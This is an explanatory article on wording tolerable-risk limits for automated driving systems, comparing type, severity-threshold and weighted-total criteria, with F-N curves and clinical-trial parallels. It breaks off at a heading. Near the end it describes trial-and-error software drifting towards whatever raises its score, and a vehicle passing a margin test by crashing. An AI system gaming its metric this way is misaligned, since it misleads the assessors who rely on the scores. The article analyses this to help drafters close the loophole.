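# Tolerable-risk criteria for automated driving: limits by severity threshold rather than by failure type

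## What a tolerable-risk criterion for automated driving says

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is engaged. No engineer can guarantee that such a system will never crash or be hit, so anyone who approves one for the road has to state how much may go wrong, and how often. A tolerable-risk criterion is a limit on how often events of a certain description may happen, usually per hour driven. The highest frequency it allows is the tolerable rate, written λ.

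If a criterion limits each type of event separately, a worse outcome can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose a regulator allows at most ten close approaches without contact and at most one collision per 10,000 hours of driving. An ADS that is slow to reopen the gap after another car cuts in sharply has eleven close approaches and no collisions in that time, so it fails. If the vehicle had hit the other car in one of those eleven events, that event would have counted as a collision instead. The ADS would then have ten close approaches and one collision, both within the limits, and it would pass.

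Two separate limits like these make up a *type criterion*, in which each kind of failure has its own limit and an event counts only under its own kind. A *threshold criterion* sets limits at several severities, and each limit covers all events of that severity or worse. With that wording, the regulator's lower limit would cover close approaches and anything worse, so the count would stay at eleven and the vehicle would still fail. Drafters can also use a *weighted total*, a single limit on the sum of all events, weighted by severity. Moving the eleventh event from one count to the other is an example of *reclassification*. The term covers both changes in what the vehicle does (it hits the car instead of missing it) and changes in how people record the event (someone logs a light contact as a near miss).

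People in the field also use "threshold" more loosely. *CAV safety benchmarking report 2021* (2021), a review for the British standards body BSI, describes RAND Corporation work in which a threshold is any minimum that a safety measure has to meet, such as a human crash rate. In a threshold criterion, the word means the severity at which counting starts.

### Risk, margins and scenarios

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and a severity class is one step on an ordered scale of how bad an outcome is. An acceptance criterion is the stated condition that a system must meet before an approver accepts its residual risk, meaning the risk that remains. A tolerable-risk criterion is one kind of acceptance criterion, a term that is now standard. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers driving functions that work as built but still handle a situation badly, has a clause on acceptance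 criteria for residual risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the robotaxi company Waymo's decision to release an automated driving system as, at its core, an assessment of the new deployment's residual risk.

A safety margin is the distance, time or braking reserve a vehicle keeps between itself and a collision. A margin violation occurs when the margin falls below its set minimum. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) applies three pass/fail criteria: no collision, a time-to-collision always above 1 second, and a brake threat number always below 0.8. Time-to-collision is the time left before impact if both vehicles keep moving as they are. The brake threat number measures how hard it would be to avoid the impact by braking, given how strongly the vehicle can brake and how quickly the braking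 builds up. At 0 there is no threat, and above 1 braking can no longer prevent the collision.

These three criteria overlap. A vehicle that hits the car ahead has normally first passed through a time-to-collision of 1 second, so it violates both the margin criterion and the collision criterion. The loophole in the regulator's example exists only if someone counts each event under a single criterion, so that a collision does not also count as a margin violation.

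Testers describe traffic situations at three levels of detail, taken from PEGASUS, a German research project on the approval of automated driving. A *functional scenario* is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in from the next lane". A *logical scenario* gives each variable a range, such as 80 to 120 km/h for the other car's speed and 5 to 40 metres for the gap. A *concrete scenario* fixes every value, say 95 km/h and 12 metres, so a simulator can run it. One functional scenario therefore covers a very large number of concrete ones. *Exposure* is how often a scenario occurs, or what share of driving time it takes up. A typical vehicle might meet a cut-in once an hour, or spend 1% of its time on a certain kind of road.

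### The scenario library behind the criterion

The threshold wording comes from *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020), a short paper on automatically marking simulated driving tests. Myers and Saigol wrote it for MUSICC, the Multi User Scenario Catalogue for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a project that ran from April 2018 to March 2020 (Saigol, 2019, *Extending automotive certification processes to handle autonomous vehicles*). Both worked at Connected Places Catapult, part of a network of British innovation centres, which led the project with the Department for Transport.

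MUSICC is a searchable database of test scenarios intended for type approval. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, explain that for ordinary cars, the authority tests one production sample as representative of the type, checking each system (brakes, emissions, noise and so on) against its own standard. These tests don't cover how the car is driven, because a human drives it. In Britain, as Saigol points out, that part of road safety rests on the driving test and the Highway Code. With an ADS, the vehicle does the driving, so type approval has to assess driving ability, as the driving test does for people.

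This takes too many simulated tests for people to review by hand, and human review would be rather subjective anyway, so Myers and Saigol needed pass/fail rules that a computer could apply. Existing law was of limited help. Some of it compares the driver with a "careful and competent" one, which is hard to compute, and some of it consists of rules that most people would expect a driver to break to avoid a crash. Koopman and colleagues had called for a "Digital Highway Code", a full and measurable specification of good driving. Myers and Saigol thought this idea was potentially powerful but would take substantial work, so they wrote criteria scenario by scenario in the meantime.

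More than 50 organisations in 12 countries tried MUSICC in its beta phase, and the Catapult released it as open-source software. As of 2020, its developers knew of no real ADS test that had used it. The pass/fail framework is a proposal with a proof of concept in a driving simulator, and it has no record of being used to approve or reject vehicles.

### Five criteria and two kinds of test

Myers and Saigol saw two gaps in earlier work. First, a scoring system has to penalise some outcomes more than others, or else define in advance exactly which outcomes are acceptable in every scenario. Following too closely is bad, for example, but it may be right if the alternative is a collision. Second, good drivers do more than respond properly to other people's mistakes. They avoid stopping just past a blind bend, even though a driver coming up behind would be responsible for not hitting them. To address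 these gaps, Myers and Saigol proposed five criteria for an ADS and a way of testing each.

| Criterion | Kind of test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | Prescriptive: no collision at all while other road users behave reasonably | An ADS can reasonably avoid all of these crashes |
| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Risk-based: a severity score that depends on how bad the collision is | Some crashes are unavoidable, but the ADS's decisions affect the risk |
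| Obey traffic rules | Both: prescriptive while others behave reasonably, a severity level otherwise | Drivers may occasionally break a rule to avoid a crash that someone else is causing |
| Leave reasonable safety margins | Risk-based: a severity level, always lower than that of a collision | A margin violation is preferable to a collision |
| Behave considerately | Risk-based: a severity level | Confusing behaviour is undesirable but may bring a benefit, such as smoother traffic |

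An ADS fails a prescriptive rule if it breaches the rule even once. If the ADS causes a collision in one concrete scenario, the authors take this as evidence of a design flaw, and the whole ADS fails. Risk-based tests are for matters where nobody can sensibly say in advance what the vehicle must achieve every time. The authors considered comparing the ADS with a reference algorithm in each scenario, which would have given a verdict every time. They rejected this because the regulator would in effect have to build and verify its own driving system, and developers might have to copy that system's decisions closely to avoid ever doing worse than it.

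A single risk-based test shows only how severe the outcome was. Suppose a car swerves into the lane four metres ahead of the ADS, which hits it at low speed. Perhaps no driver could have avoided the impact, or perhaps a more cautious ADS would have slowed down earlier. One run can't distinguish between these explanations, and the authors accept that a good ADS might sometimes crash. A run without a crash is equally inconclusive, since the same vehicle may do badly in the next hundred. Because the criterion limits the rate of outcomes, the tester has to estimate that rate from many runs. For each functional scenario, the tester draws concrete scenarios about as often as they occur in real traffic, runs them, assigns each outcome a severity level and calculates the proportion at each level. The tester then uses exposure to relate these proportions to driving time, and statistical tests to account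 for chance.

### The criterion and its footnote

Myers and Saigol set a limit for each severity level: "no functional scenario should cause events of severity ≥ sᵢ at a rate > λᵢ" per unit of time that the vehicle is in use. The severity classes s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are in rising order, and each has its own tolerable rate, λᵢ. Myers and Saigol give the example of the four levels in ISO 26262, the standard for failures in vehicle electronics, which run from S0 (cosmetic damage) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

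Because the criterion uses "≥", its counts are nested, and each event counts at its own severity level and every lower one. Suppose that s₁ is a margin violation, s₂ a collision without injury and s₃ a collision with injury. A margin violation then counts only against λ₁, while an injury collision counts against λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. An event that gets worse stays in every count it was already in and may join others, so no count can fall because of it. If the sign were "=", this would be a type criterion with severity classes as the types, and a vehicle could lower one count by having events severe enough to fall into the next class up.

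The authors explain in a two-sentence footnote that stating the limits this way prevents an ADS from escaping a failure through a higher severity score. For example, an ADS that is about to fail on safety margins "cannot pass by having a collision instead". The paper does not prove this or compare the wording with alternatives, and its conclusions do not return to the point.

The prescriptive rule already covers part of the problem that the footnote addresses. An ADS that follows too closely and hits a car that brakes reasonably has caused a collision, so it fails immediately, whatever its margin count. The footnote's threshold wording is needed for collisions that begin with someone else's unreasonable behaviour, such as the sharp cut-in. The framework tolerates these collisions at some rate, so a margin violation could be hidden among them. Without the prescriptive rule, the threshold wording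 would have to cover both kinds of collision.

The wording also assumes a single scale that covers both collisions and margin violations. ISO 26262's levels do not provide one, since even S0 is a level of damage, but the authors' requirement that a margin violation always rank below a collision gives the outline of one. Other testers have built such scales. *High-Dimensional Fault Tolerance Testing of Highly Automated Vehicles Based on Low-Rank Models* (2024) scores each test with one number, which is the severity of the collision if there is one and the negative of the time-to-collision if there is not.

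Recent work also uses limits that group the worst outcomes together. *When and How Severely* (2026) sorts the failures of AI driving models into bands from C0 to C5 and reports the combined share in C4 and C5 for each scenario, which is 11.8% at stop signals and 2.9% in lane keeping. This share doesn't change when a failure worsens from C4 to C5. Myers and Saigol limit a rate per unit of time, but this measure is a share of failures, so it falls when a model has additional harmless failures. *When and How Severely* therefore also requires a limit on the image noise under which the model may operate.

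### CertiCAV and after

Myers and Saigol left the values of λ to regulators, who they said should take stakeholders' views into account. They expected a follow-up project, CertiCAV, to collect opinions on what the safety goals should be. Connected Places Catapult carried out CertiCAV for the Department for Transport, with WMG, the University of Warwick's engineering group, as partner.

The CertiCAV project's main result was its Assurance Paper of June 2021, a framework for judging the behaviour of highly automated vehicles before they go on the market. In Connected Places Catapult's *Assuring the safety of connected and autonomous vehicles* (2021), Saigol, the project's technical lead, lists among the framework's new ideas a set of "Deployment Risk Classifications" and a method for turning safety goals and the existing rules of the road into requirements and then measurable indicators. BSI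 adds that the project defined nine principles of good driving, which include avoiding collisions whether or not the vehicle would help to cause them, and that it produced a library of behaviours and a codified Highway Code. CertiCAV therefore took up the approach that the 2020 paper had put off.

Neither account mentions a limit on events of a given severity or worse. The nine principles keep the 2020 paper's distinction between collisions the vehicle causes and collisions it does not, but that distinction does not specify how to count either kind. It is unclear whether CertiCAV kept the threshold wording. The 2020 paper is still the source to cite for that wording and the reason behind it.

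British policy has since moved towards a standard expressed in words. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a June consultation on the principles for authorising self-driving vehicles, proposes a level of safety equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers. A draft United Nations regulation, which should come into force in early 2027 if governments adopt it, uses nearly the same phrase. Myers and Saigol gave this phrase as an example of a comparison too subjective for automated marking. To apply the standard in a test programme, someone will have to say how many events of each severity such a driver has per hour, and then choose between "of this kind" and "of this severity or worse".

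## Three ways to word the criterion, compared on the same figures

A drafter can compare the wordings "of this kind" and "of this severity or worse" by applying both to the same figures. Suppose a regulator sets limits of 100 margin violations, 10 contacts and 1 serious injury per million hours of driving, where a contact is any collision that seriously injures nobody. The numbers are illustrative, and the comparison treats each vehicle's count as its true rate, ignoring chance variation.

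Vehicle A has 104 margin violations, 2 contacts and no serious injuries. Vehicle B meets the same 106 encounters and handles 100 of them exactly as A does. It handles the other six worse, making contact where A only violated the margin. B therefore has 98 margin violations, 8 contacts and no serious injuries.

| Count per million hours | Limit | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin violations only | 100 | 104 (over) | 98 |
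| Contacts only | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Margin violations or worse | 100 | 106 (over) | 106 (over) |
| Contacts or worse | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Serious injuries | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A fails the type criterion and B passes it, although B is the worse vehicle. Both fail the threshold criterion, because each has 106 events that are margin violations or worse. The third criterion sets a limit of 200 on a weighted total, with weights of 1 for a margin violation, 20 for a contact and 500 for a serious injury. A passes with 104 + (2 × 20) = 144, and B fails with 98 + (8 × 20) = 258.

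Under the type criterion, more severe outcomes can turn a fail into a pass, but only while the higher classes have room left under their limits. A vehicle with 110 margin violations and nothing else fails, but it would pass if ten of them had ended in contact. With 111, it would pass if ten had ended in contact and one in a serious injury. Similarly, a vehicle with 11 contacts fails, while one with 10 contacts and a serious injury passes.

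Changing the wording also changes how strict the limits are. The type criterion allows 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 events, while the threshold criterion with the same numbers allows 100. Any vehicle that passes the threshold version also passes the type version, but the reverse is not true. A drafter who wants to reword an existing type criterion without failing any vehicle that now passes can set each threshold's limit to the sum of the type limits at or above that severity, which gives 111, 11 and 1. A and B would then both pass. B would lose its advantage over A, and a vehicle with few contacts would be allowed more margin violations than before.

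### Why a worse outcome cannot help under thresholds

The result for A and B holds for any number of classes and any limits. Number the severity classes from 1 (mildest) to k (worst), and let nⱼ be the number of events in class j. The count at threshold i is

Nᵢ = nᵢ + nᵢ₊₁ + … + n_k,

which is the number of events in class i or worse. The vehicle passes if Nᵢ ≤ Lᵢ at every threshold, where Lᵢ is the tolerable rate λᵢ multiplied by the hours driven.

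If one event in class a gets worse and moves to a higher class b, Nᵢ rises by one at each threshold above a, up to and including b, and stays the same at all the others. Because no Nᵢ falls, a vehicle that was over a limit before the change is still over it afterwards, so a worse outcome can never turn a fail into a pass. If several events get worse, the same argument applies to each in turn. Going from A to B moves six events from class 1 to class 2, which leaves N₁ at 106 and raises N₂ from 2 to 8.

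Under a type criterion the vehicle has to satisfy nⱼ ≤ Lⱼ instead, and nₐ falls by one when the event leaves class a.

The proof assumes that the limits, the driving hours and the list of events stay the same. If a contact ends a test run early and the vehicle misses later encounters, its counts may still fall. They may also fall if an assessor removes a collision from the record because another driver caused it. The counting rules have to prevent both, because the wording of the criterion can't.

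Separate limits do no harm if they divide events by cause, because the loophole arises only when the categories are outcomes. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, quote a Norwegian offshore rule that each accident type should impair an installation's main safety functions less than once in 10,000 years. A fire that gets worse stays under the same limit. Myers and Saigol's limits for each functional scenario divide events similarly, so a cut-in stays under the cut-in limit even if it ends in a crash.

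Drafters can create such categories without noticing. Many industries use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence in which an analyst places each undesired event in a cell. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter on risk limits, points out that a matrix generally leaves out the cumulative effect of several possible events. A drafter who reads one permitted frequency off each consequence column has written a type criterion.

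### Weighted totals and the threshold counts

A weighted total is W = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w_k n_k, where wⱼ is the weight of an event in class j. Suppose the weights are never negative and never fall as severity rises, which is the least anyone would ask of them. The total can then be rewritten in terms of the threshold counts:

W = w₁N₁ + (w₂ − w₁)N₂ + … + (w_k − w_{k−1})N_k.

With weights of 1, 20 and 500, this becomes N₁ + 19N₂ + 480N₃. A serious injury appears in all three counts, so it contributes 1 + 19 + 480 = 500, its assigned weight. For vehicle B the formula gives 106 + (19 × 8) = 258, the same score as before.

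None of the multipliers in the rewritten formula is negative, so if one vehicle's counts are at least as high as another's at every threshold, its total is at least as high whatever the weights. Conversely, if one vehicle's total is at least as high as another's whatever the weights, its counts are at least as high at every threshold, because each Nᵢ is itself a weighted total, with weight 0 below class i and weight 1 from class i upwards. Economists use the same comparison for uncertain payoffs and call it first-order stochastic dominance.

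When one vehicle is worse at every threshold, people can say it is worse without agreeing on how to weight different kinds of harm, which they rarely do. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes decisions. It notes that adding up different kinds of harm may need weighting factors, and that no generally agreed values exist, for example for a child's death compared with an elderly person's.

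When one vehicle has more margin violations and the other has more contacts, which one ranks better can depend on the weight given to a contact. Vehicle A has 104 margin violations and 2 contacts, or 106 events in all, while a second vehicle has 40 margin violations and 12 contacts, or 52 in all. If a contact weighs 20 times as much as a margin violation, A is better, with a weighted total of 144 against 280. If it weighs 5 times as much, the second vehicle is better, with 100 against 114. The order changes at a weight of 6.4, and a regulator cannot use arithmetic alone to determine which side of 6.4 is right.

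In the rewritten formula, a separate limit on margin violations is a weighted total with weights of 1, 0 and 0. This is a flaw because it gives a collision less weight than a near miss.

### What the limits leave out

Limits by severity threshold can also miss a difference in safety. Vehicle C has 96 margin violations and 2 contacts, and vehicle D has 90 and 8. Both pass, because each has 98 events in all and is under the limit of 10 contacts or worse. Six encounters that were margin violations for C are collisions for D, but this doesn't change the result. An engineer could make the software slightly smoother while adding six contacts per million hours, and the vehicle would still pass unless the count exceeded 10.

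Two vehicles can both pass with very different weighted scores. A vehicle with 100 margin violations and nothing worse exactly meets the limit for the lowest severity threshold. A vehicle with 90 margin violations, 9 contacts and 1 serious injury exactly meets all three limits. With weights of 1, 20 and 500, the first scores 100 and the second scores 770.

Haugen and Rausand list requirements for a measure of risk, including that it be robust against manipulation and sensitive to changes in risk. The type criterion is not robust against manipulation. The threshold criterion is, but it is insensitive to changes in risk that stay within a limit.

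Regulators in other fields deal with the spare room below a limit by adding a duty to reduce risk further. In HSE's framework, whoever creates a risk below the limit of tolerability must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Under a duty like that, D's manufacturer would have to explain why it could not prevent the six extra contacts at reasonable cost. Myers and Saigol acknowledge that tolerability criteria often include a level of risk subject to such a duty, but they put finding ways to reduce the risk outside the scope of their framework. A regulator that adopted only their criterion would therefore not require manufacturers to reduce risk below the limits.

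Unlike thresholds, a weighted total is sensitive to the choice of weights. C scores 136 and passes, while D scores 250 and fails. But D would pass with a score of 194 if a contact weighed 13, and fail with 202 if it weighed 14. A verdict that depends on whether a contact is 13 or 14 times as bad as a close pass would be hard to defend in public.

The total also allows trades between classes. Over 10 million hours the limit becomes 2,000. Suppose one vehicle has 900 margin violations, 20 contacts and no serious injuries in that time, and another has 400 margin violations, 20 contacts and 1 serious injury. Both score 1,300. On this scale, avoiding 500 margin violations makes up for seriously injuring one more person. Some exchange rate may be reasonable, since every margin violation carries some chance of injury. But somebody still has to choose it, and a developer can meet the limit by working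 on whichever class is cheapest to improve.

### Using thresholds and a total together

A regulator can require a vehicle to pass both tests. Requiring both keeps the property proved above, because a worse outcome cannot lower a threshold count or a total whose weights rise with severity.

| Vehicle | Margin violations / contacts / serious injuries | Type | Threshold | Weighted total | Threshold and total |
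|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 104 / 2 / 0 | Fail | Fail | Pass (144) | Fail |
| B | 98 / 8 / 0 | Pass | Fail | Fail (258) | Fail |
| C | 96 / 2 / 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass (136) | Pass |
| D | 90 / 8 / 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail (250) | Fail |

Only C passes both, which seems right, but with these figures the limit of 200 on the total makes most of the threshold limits redundant. Every contact or worse adds at least 20 to the total, so a vehicle within that limit can have at most 10 of them. Every serious injury adds 500, so the total permits at most 0.4 per million hours, which is stricter than the threshold limit of 1. Only the threshold limit of 100 on margin violations or worse rules out anything that the total would permit.

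To keep every limit active with these weights, the drafter would have to set the limit on the total between 500 and 770, and D would then pass again. Weights of 1, 15 and 150 with a limit of 200 keep every limit active and still fail D, which scores 210, but they make a serious injury only ten times as bad as a contact. A drafter who combines the tests should check that each class's threshold limit multiplied by its weight is less than the limit on the total. If it isn't, the threshold limit for that class is redundant.

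Adding a separate limit on one type of failure can undo the benefit of threshold limits. Suppose the drafter keeps the threshold limits but adds a limit of 90 on margin violations alone. A vehicle with 95 margin violations and no contacts fails. If five of those violations had ended in contact, the vehicle would have 90 margin violations and five contacts, still 95 events in all, and it would pass.

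Thresholds seem the better choice for setting limits because there is little agreement on weights. A weighted total is more useful for comparing vehicles that have already passed, or successive versions of the same software, where a disputed weight could change the ranking without allowing an unsafe vehicle on the road.

### F-N curves

Safety engineers have long used thresholds for accidents that may kill many people at once. An F-N curve plots, for each number of deaths N, the frequency F of accidents that kill N *or more* people. Both axes are usually logarithmic. If a chemical plant has one accident in 100 years that kills exactly 10 people and one in 1,000 years that kills exactly 100, F is 0.011 per year for N up to 10, 0.001 for N from 11 to 100, and zero above 100. F(N) is therefore the same kind of count as Nᵢ, with one severity class for each number of deaths.

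HSE words its own limit this way, proposing to treat an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year for a single major industrial activity. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses FN-curves to compare fatal railway accidents with those on the roads and in the air between 1967 and 2001.

A regulator can also draw a limit line across the whole chart. TU Delft gives the usual line as F(n) ≤ C/n^α, where C is the tolerable frequency of accidents with at least one death and α sets how steeply the line falls. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare if α = 1, and a hundred times as rare if α = 2. The Dutch line for industrial installations has C = 10⁻³ and α = 2, so it allows accidents with 10 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years and those with 100 or more at most once in 10 million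 years.

### The objection to limit lines

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They preferred to minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. They objected to using a line to pass or fail a system, and their argument applies equally to a threshold criterion for vehicles.

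Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument with a measure v, the highest value of F(n) divided by the limit at any n. A system is tolerable if v is 1 or less. Because v depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line, or exceeds it most, the rest of the curve doesn't affect the result, which is why C and D both pass.

Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* quantifies this effect for the line 0.01/n. A system with only one possible accident, which lies exactly on the line, causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, whether the accident kills 1 person or 1,000. A system whose curve touches the line at every whole number up to 1,000 causes about 0.075 deaths a year, 7.5 times as many, but the criterion does not distinguish between them. In the rewritten formula above, with a weight of one per death, the average number of deaths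 is F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on, which for the second system is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075.

The charge of inconsistency is that the result can depend on whether a regulator judges systems separately or together. Evans and Høj take a limit line of 1/n and two systems, one with 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people and one with 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100. For each system v, the highest ratio of frequency to limit, is 1, so each is just tolerable. Judged together against the sum of their limits, 2/n, the pair should also be just tolerable. But the combined frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.11 against a limit of 0.2, and for 100 or more deaths it is 0.01 against 0.02. The pair's v is therefore 0.55, and it passes with almost half its allowance unused.

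The error is always lenient. If both systems are under their own lines, their sum is under the combined line, but the sum can also be under it when both systems are over their own lines. If both accident frequencies were 80% higher, each system would fail with v = 1.8, but their combined value would be 0.99, which passes.

The same thing can happen when a vehicle has to meet the limits of 100, 10 and 1 in each of two scenarios. Suppose it has 120 margin violations and 2 contacts in cut-ins, and 20 margin violations and 12 contacts at junctions. It fails at cut-ins on total events (122) and at junctions on contacts (12). If the regulator pools the scenarios and doubles the limits, the vehicle passes, with 154 total events against a limit of 200 and 14 contacts against a limit of 20. Myers and Saigol avoid that leniency by testing each functional scenario separately, but the result then depends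 on the boundaries between scenarios.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, points out that moving activities from one airline to another could change whether each is acceptable. An operator might also benefit from splitting a large plant into smaller legal entities if each then gets the full limit. Dutch rules at first made this unattractive, because each new entity became a neighbour exposed to the other's individual risk, and one would almost certainly have had to close. The government dropped that provision in 2004. The problem comes from giving the same limit to businesses of different sizes, and a weighted total would have it too. A plant with 1.5 times the permitted average harm could split in half, and each half would pass.

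### How defenders answer

HSE concedes that F-N curves have drawbacks, but says that "in the absence of much else" they have proved helpful if used sensibly. That defence is practical and does not resolve the inconsistency. HSE makes a better case elsewhere in the same document, where it says that decisions based only on weighing costs against benefits set no upper bound on risk. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, so its framework sets upper limits on risk and applies cost-benefit reasoning below them.

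Dutch authorities apply the line even less strictly. According to TU Delft, they use it as a reference, and an authority has to give reasons for accepting a plant whether or not it exceeds the line. For flood defences, Dutch engineers calculate the failure probability allowed by each of three criteria (individual risk, large accidents and economic cost) and can then apply the strictest. In the textbook's example, the individual limit is stricter in small flood-prone areas where between 1 and 10 people might die, and the limit on large accidents is stricter where many more could.

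A limit line can still reject a plant that causes less harm on average than one it accepts. Jongejan considers a decision maker who finds a plant just acceptable and draws the line along that plant's curve. Any increase in either of the plant's two possible accidents then puts it over the line, as the decision maker would want. But a second plant with slightly more large accidents and far fewer small ones would also be over the line, even if its average harm were lower. A total therefore suits someone who cares only about average harm, while a limit line suits someone who thinks large accidents need a separate limit and accepts that it will occasionally produce results like this.

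Thresholds also involve value judgements about severity, because the spacing of the limits implies weights. Høj calculates these weights for limit lines. If a single death is valued at 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of 2 implies 700 million per death in an accident that kills 100. A slope of 3 puts the extra harm of a 1,000-death accident at about 7,000 trillion francs, while the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. He recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents instead. The limits of 100, 10 and 1 for vehicles imply a milder judgement of the same kind. A vehicle with events in only one class reaches its limit at 100 margin violations, 10 contacts or 1 serious injury, so the limits treat these as equivalent.

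Even a single total can have the loophole, with more deaths improving the result, if its formula is more elaborate than a sum. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a national limit on the average number of deaths per year plus three times the standard deviation, to allow for public aversion to disasters. This score rises whenever a rare accident gets worse, but it may not when a frequent one does. Suppose one person dies in half of all years and nobody dies in the rest. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the score is 2. If one person dies every year, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the score falls to 1 although twice as many people die.

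Neither side in the dispute over limit lines has a reason to return to separate limits for each outcome. Average harm, with weights that rise with the number of deaths, is a weighted total like those already described, so making an accident worse can't lower it.

### Composite endpoints in clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they decide what to count in a drug trial. Some cancer trials measure *time to progression*, which is how long tumours take to grow, and leave out patients who die first. A drug that kills some patients before their tumours grow may then look better than a drug that kills nobody. A common alternative, *progression-free survival*, measures the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies, whichever comes first, so patients who die are still counted.

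A measure that combines several outcomes in this way is a *composite endpoint*. Trials of heart drugs often count death from heart disease, non-fatal heart attack and non-fatal stroke together. A composite can mislead because it is like a threshold criterion with only its lowest threshold. Suppose that among 1,000 untreated patients, 150 go into hospital and survive, and 20 die. Among 1,000 treated patients, 110 go into hospital and survive, and 35 die. The composite falls from 170 to 145, although 15 more people have died. Researchers therefore also report the deaths separately, which amounts to adding the higher threshold.

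Many trials also count only the first event for each patient. Someone who goes into hospital in March and dies in June is then counted in the composite as a hospital admission. An assessor of automated vehicles would make the same mistake by logging an encounter when the safety margin ran out and ignoring the collision a second later.

Some heart-failure trials try to avoid both lumping outcomes together and choosing weights for them. They compare treated and untreated patients in pairs, first on survival and then, if the two tie on survival, on hospital admissions. No number of admissions can outweigh a death within a pair, but a drug with more deaths can still come out ahead across the whole trial if its patients do better on admissions in enough of the other pairs.

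## How a worse outcome can improve a safety-margin result

The arithmetic allows a vehicle to pass a formal margin test by crashing. Myers and Saigol say an ADS could swap a margin violation for a collision, but neither they nor the studies below report a case where one did.

Related effects are well documented and have different causes. People sometimes exploit a scoring rule on purpose. Software that learns by trial and error can drift towards whatever raises its score, without anyone intending it. Sometimes a bad outcome looks better only because of how a simulator or assessor records it. A regulator can prohibit deliberate exploitation, but a recording error recurs in every run until somebody changes the recording rule.

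Margin counts matter more than their place at the bottom of the severity scale suggests. Where serious crashes are too rare to measure, Myers and Saigol recommend relying on less serious outcomes, such as how often safety margins erode. If crashing improves the margin count, the count will mislead assessors exactly when they have little other evidence.

### Runs that end at contact

Myers and Saigol's scoring scripts give each simulated run a single severity level, so a count of margin violations alone presumably leaves out any run in which a violation was followed by a collision. Their simulator extension logs the data from each run, so an assessor can easily correct this by rescoring the log under a different rule, without repeating the test.

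The log is less useful if the run stops at contact, as is common in simulation. *InDRiVE* (2025), a study of driving software trained in a simulator, ends both training and evaluation runs at any collision. In such runs, a measure that adds up the time a vehicle spends too close to others stops growing at impact.

*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) explains two measures of this kind, both based on time-to-collision (TTC), and credits them to Minderhoud and Bovy (2001). *Time-exposed TTC* is the total time that TTC spends below a chosen threshold. *Time-integrated TTC* adds up how far TTC falls below the threshold over that time, so a second spent at a TTC of 0.5 seconds counts for more than one at 1.9 seconds.

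Suppose the time-to-collision (TTC) threshold is 2 seconds and the planned run lasts 60 seconds. Vehicle E's TTC to the car ahead falls below the threshold three times, for 2 seconds each time, and the vehicle backs off without contact. Its TTC averages 1.5 seconds during these spells and never falls below 1.2 seconds. Vehicle F closes on the car ahead at a steady speed without braking and hits it after 30 seconds, which ends the run.

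| Measure | Vehicle E (no contact) | Vehicle F (crash) | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time below 2 seconds | 6 s | 2 s | E |
| Shortfall added up over time | 3 s² | 2 s² | E |
| Share of the run below 2 seconds | 10% | 6.7% | E |
| Lowest TTC | 1.2 s | 0 s | F |
| Collisions | 0 | 1 | F |

At a steady closing speed, TTC falls by one second every second, so F takes exactly 2 seconds to get from the threshold to the impact, whether the gap closes at 10 km/h or 100 km/h. If F had accelerated into the other car, it would have spent less than 2 seconds below the threshold and scored even better. If it had braked too late to avoid the impact, it would have scored worse than it did without braking.

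The integrated measure does a little better, but it still ranks E as worse than F. F's TTC averages 1 second over its last 2 seconds, which gives a shortfall of 2 × 1 = 2, while E's shortfall is 6 × 0.5 = 3. If E's TTC had averaged more than about 1.67 seconds while it was too close, F would have ranked as worse. Dividing by the length of the run makes the ranking depend on when the crash happens. F's share would have been higher than E's if it had crashed in the first 20 seconds, and lower if it had crashed later.

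The flaw affects only measures that accumulate over a run. The lowest TTC ranks the two vehicles correctly, because TTC reaches zero at contact. A rule that TTC must stay above 1 second throughout, like the one in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, would pass E and fail F. But the lowest TTC doesn't show how long the danger lasted, so researchers added the other two measures.

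TTC can also miss the approach to a crash. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* that treating each vehicle as a single moving point gives an infinite TTC in many junction scenes, because two points on crossing paths rarely reach the same place at the same instant. A vehicle could then drive into the side of another without spending any time below the threshold. After building test software for the CertiCAV project, Saigol wrote in Connected Places Catapult's *Getting safety metrics right for connected and autonomous vehicles* that collisions and TTC are inadequate measures by themselves.

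The effect results from the counting method, so it can occur without anyone intending it. In Myers and Saigol's framework, it matters only for collisions that the prescriptive rule doesn't cover.

### A benchmark that rewarded stopping early

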